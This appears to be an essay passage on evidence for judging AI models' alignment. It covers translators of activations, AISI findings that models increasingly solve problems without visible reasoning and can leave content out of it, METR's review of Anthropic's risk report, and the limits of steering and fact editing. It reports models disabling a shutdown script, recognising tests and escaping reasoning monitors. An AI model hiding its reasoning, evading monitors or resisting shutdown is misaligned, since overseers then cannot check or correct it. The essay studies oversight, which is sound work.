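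A sentence is much easier to use than a list of features, and the oracles were one of the two most successful internal tools in AuditBench. They improved on chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. But a fluent sentence can be false, as Anthropic's researchers concede about their own translator. This may happen for the same reason that GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", which is that a model produces likely text when the evidence is faint.

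A translator's false reports matter most when what people are looking for is rare. Suppose a translator reports a plan to deceive in 80% of the responses that involve one and 5% of those that don't. If one response in 1,000 involves such a plan, then out of 100,000 responses the translator will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged responses will involve a plan to deceive.

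Asking the translator again may not help. If its false alarms were independent, five in a row would happen about once in three million harmless responses. But if it reports deception because the conversation is about deception, it will probably do so all five times.

Researchers can find out how much of a description comes from the activations by giving the translator only the text of the conversation. If it produces an equally good description, reading the activations has added nothing. It also helps to treat each description as a lead to follow up, as the AuditBench investigator could by questioning the suspect model. But following leads can waste time. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent time on those false confessions that it could have spent exploring. This is probably why it did so much worse with that tool than with no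 tool.

### Written reasoning is telling people less

The reasoning that many models write before they answer has been one of the most convenient sources of behavioural evidence. The Google DeepMind team, for example, used it to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script. It is less clear how far to trust this reasoning. In the documentation for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it expected monitoring reasoning to be quite valuable but had no good way to decide when to trust a monitor.

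The text that models write is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the institute used maths problems to measure how much models can do without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and none of that work is visible in its text. The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

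Newer models are also better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers gave explicit instructions in these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might get worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

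This strengthens the case for inspection in one way, because if a model solves a hard problem without writing anything down, the work must take place in its activations and its output won't show the steps. But that doesn't mean inspection can recover them. Tracing often failed to give satisfying insight even into Claude 3.5 Haiku, and adding 36 and 59 is much simpler than solving a 40-minute competition problem. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

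### METR's review of a company's safety argument

A company has to combine all these kinds of evidence into a single judgement before relying on a model for important work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way the current models learned, and the company's alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

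Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as fairly lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published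 evidence suggested.

The part of the argument that the reviewers found most convincing depends on knowing what a model can't do, rather than on knowing what it is trying to do, whether from its internals or from its behaviour in tests. That part will get weaker as models improve. In June, METR was already unable to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its tasks.

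## Does being able to change a behaviour show that one understands it?

Many researchers treat a successful change to a model as proof that they have understood the part they changed. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain pattern in the activations represents politeness and predicts that weakening it will make the model ruder. If the model becomes ruder, the pattern is a cause of its politeness. According to Woodward, a person can explain an outcome if they can say how it would change under a range of interventions. Sharkey and colleagues likewise define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve practical goals, such as more precise control.

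Their definition counts control only if it comes from knowledge of the mechanism, and one successful change is weak evidence of such knowledge. In the network that scores film reviews, adding the pattern (1, −1) to the activations A and B adds 2 to every score. It raises "not good" from −1 to 1, but it also raises a review with only "good" from 1 to 3 and a review with neither word from 0 to 2. Someone who tried only "not good" might predict its new score exactly and still wrongly think they had found the network's switch for negation.

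### Control without knowledge of the mechanism

The most common ways of changing a model require no knowledge of its mechanisms. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on examples of the behaviour they want, and the training procedure computes the changes to the weights. Prompting doesn't require access to the weights. Steering alters the model's activations, but the usual method of subtracting one set of average activations from another is the same whether the target is politeness, French or refusals.

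*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, most methods could learn from 144 examples, half of which expressed it. The researchers then gave the model ordinary instructions and used each method to try to make it include the concept in its answers. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method got no credit for incoherent text about the concept.

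They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Producing it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
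| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for producing them, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept can work poorly for adding it. Prompting produced concepts best, and its lead was much larger on the bigger of the two models.

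The comparison put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because it relied on automatic feature labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and set the steering strength separately for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA's score but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting may seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

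Control is still a poor measure of understanding, even though that complaint about the contest between methods is fair. If it were a good one, a person who typed "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" would understand the model better than the researchers who had located the concept in its activations.

Some newer steering methods do beat prompting at getting a concept into an answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured damage to qualities such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than their main prompting method also did more damage on average. The average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a user who cares about only one might rank the methods differently. Steering also lets the user adjust its strength continuously, which prompting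 does not.

### How far steering carries over

If a steering direction captured how a model represents a behaviour, it should also work on prompts unlike those used to find it. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) gives some support for this. Behaviours that were easy to steer on familiar prompts were usually easy to steer in new settings too, such as when the user had asked for the opposite behaviour. The behaviours that were easy to steer were also largely the same in a Llama model and a Qwen model, despite the models' different designs and training.

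This doesn't mean that most behaviours are easy to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reviewing the same research, stresses that steering often works poorly on new prompts or after minor rephrasing. Even on familiar prompts, some answers barely change and others move the wrong way. Averages can hide these failures. If steering shifts 70 answers by 2 points in the intended direction and 30 answers by 1 point in the opposite direction, the average is still a shift of 1.1 points in the intended direction.

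Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. The directions often differed from one another, so the success of one is little evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired training examples pointed roughly the same way, which lets researchers spot doubtful cases before steering.

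Yang and colleagues took directions trained on English text and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, directions computed as a simple difference between averages increased expression of the concept by about 0.31 points on the two-point scale, the same as in English. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. A researcher could therefore have correctly predicted that the concept would carry over to other languages without foreseeing that many of the answers would become much worse.

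### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Understanding can also fail to bring control, as when researchers seem to know where a model stores something but can't use that knowledge to change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, and used it to guide a method for rewriting them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating facts this way helps with rewriting them.

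Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run of one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations from the first run at one word and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.46, those activations have restored about half of the lost probability, since (0.46 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.5. Repeating this for every word and layer gives a map of where the model carries the fact.

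To edit the fact, a method called ROME changes the weights in one block of neurons. It treats the block's output weights, W, as a memory that turns a pattern of activations k, here the pattern for the Space Needle, into a set of numbers Wk that helps to produce "Seattle". Suppose the editor has found another set, v, that would produce "Paris". The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the block now outputs the numbers for Paris when given the pattern for the Space Needle. A pattern at right angles to k produces the same output as before. If a pattern shares a component of 0.3 with k, its output changes by 30% as much, which could disturb the model's answers about other landmarks. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to limit these side effects.

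Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing locates a fact barely helps predict how well an edit to a given layer will work. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduced correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME normally edits layer 6, where its average score was 99%, but it scored above 96% in every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

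ROME's edits succeed almost everywhere, so its scores leave little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiments covered short factual statements in fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for much larger models.

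Hase and colleagues think causal tracing can show where a model carries a fact when it processes a prompt. They think this is a different question from where an edit would change the model's output, because an edit elsewhere can override that information.

MEMIT, a later editing method from Meng's team, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once, but tracing didn't predict its success any better. More recent work tries to remove concepts from a model using sparse autoencoder features. The harder test is whether the model draws the right conclusions from an edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites research in which edits often failed to change logically related facts. A model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris might still say that visitors pay for their tickets in dollars, and checking only the edited sentence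 would miss this.

### When other parts compensate

Removing an important part of a language model can make that part look unimportant, even though removal, the test Jonas and Kording used on their chip's transistors, seems more direct than editing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer. The second was how much that answer's score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

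"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares how much a layer directly contributes to a model's preferred answer with how much support for that answer falls when the layer is disabled. The second measure was expected to be at least as large as the first, because disabling a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer partly made up for a disabled one by contributing more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some later neuron blocks that normally push against the preferred answer also pushed less hard.

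Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the score for the right answer, a later one adds 1, and a neuron block subtracts 1, for a total of 3. A researcher removes the first layer. The later layer now adds 2.5 points and the neuron block subtracts only 0.5, so the total is 2. The score has fallen by only 1 point, although the removed layer had contributed 3.

McGrath and colleagues found such self-repair even in a model that never had to learn to cope without some of its parts, because its training didn't randomly switch any off. They also found that removing an attention layer mostly affected only one later attention layer, so a researcher who measures all the later layers can often see where the compensation occurs.

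Layers also counteract each other in an unmodified model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite. If both contributions are the same size, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

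Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often requires a very large push because the next layer may remove part of whatever the researcher adds. The effect was absent from the GPT-2 and Phi models, so it doesn't occur in all language models. Where it occurs, a weak response to steering is poor evidence that the researcher chose the wrong pattern.

### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

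An intervention can also change a behaviour as expected and still mislead researchers about how the model produces it. Makelov and colleagues studied patching along a single direction, which copies only one component of the activations from one prompt to another. In their example, patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" might change the answer from Rome to Paris, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the direction represents the landmark's location.

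Suppose a block has only two activations, with values (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The first activation differs between the landmarks, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both, but would push the answer towards Paris if it became active. The model normally gets its answer from elsewhere.

Now the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two prompts differ along it only because of the first activation, but the patch changes both activations equally. Adding (1, 1) to the Colosseum's activations gives (0, 1), which turns on the second activation, and the model answers "Paris". The researcher has controlled the answer through a pathway that neither prompt uses.

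Makelov and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2, where the task is to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name of whoever receives a drink. They found a direction in one block of neurons that seemed to record which name came first, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and this one passed further checks, so they don't reject patching altogether.

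Their result may also explain why it is so easy to edit facts by changing weights that don't store them. They proved that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so such an edit could work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They judge an explanation by how often it correctly predicts the model's answer after an intervention. If it is always right, they consider it faithful to the model under those interventions. On this view, finding an unused pathway that changes the answer would show something about what the model can do.

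They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test rejects good explanations. The test keeps only the part of a direction that later weights can read, and checks whether patching still works. Their example is a network that copies its input x, with three hidden numbers, x, 0 and x, and an output equal to twice the second plus the third. Both sides accept that the third number carries the signal. But when they patched from x = 1 to x = 5 along only the readable part of that direction, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends, however, on the length of the readable part, which is shorter than the original direction. If it is first stretched back to length 1, the patch gives hidden numbers of 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

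Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching the suspicious directions in the neuron blocks produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, while patching the direction in the residual stream did so about 70% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch narrowed the gap between the two names. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it closes about half of that gap without changing the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the neuron blocks hold hardly any of this information and that the search there failed.

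The reply weakens the evidence that misleading pathways are common, but the example with two activations still shows that they are possible. Whether they matter depends on the researcher's goal. The diagonal direction can be used to make the model say "Paris", but it is a false explanation of why the model says "Paris" about the Eiffel Tower, because that answer doesn't depend on the second activation. One can check this by holding the second activation at zero while the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt, which changes nothing because it was already zero. However, because of self-repair, removing a part the model does use may also change very little, so researchers have to trace what happens in later layers to tell whether the model uses that part.

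### Predicting many changes in advance

A researcher can use trial and error to find one way of changing a model's behaviour, without understanding why it works. Luck is much less likely to explain correct predictions of what many different changes will do, what else they will affect and where they will stop working. Someone who can make such predictions has a far better claim to understand the model, whether the changes are to its prompts, activations or weights.

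Steering has many side effects to predict. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model rate the answers for 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

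Many of the effects were lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Researchers often try to predict side effects by checking how similar two steering directions are. Similarity can't predict this lopsidedness, because it is the same whichever direction is steered. It explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects.

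Ong and colleagues instead built a forecast from ordinary, unsteered text. They learned a map W that estimates how activations at the steered layer affect those at a later layer, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is the dot product of Wv and r. Suppose v is (1, 0), the map turns it into (0.5, −0.2), and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). The forecast is then −0.2, meaning fewer refusals. Comparing v with the probe directly would give 0 and miss the effect.

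For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The model's internals therefore provide some predictive knowledge, although the method doesn't identify a circuit for any of the behaviours. It also doesn't reliably predict how large the side effects will be, and knowing only which behaviours steering usually disturbs is a more accurate way to pick out the largest ones.

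Forecasts of this quality can help a developer decide which behaviours to check before using a steered model. The developer couldn't use them to work out how much of the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour came from the model no longer recognising tests and how much was a side effect of the steering, because that depends on the size of each effect.
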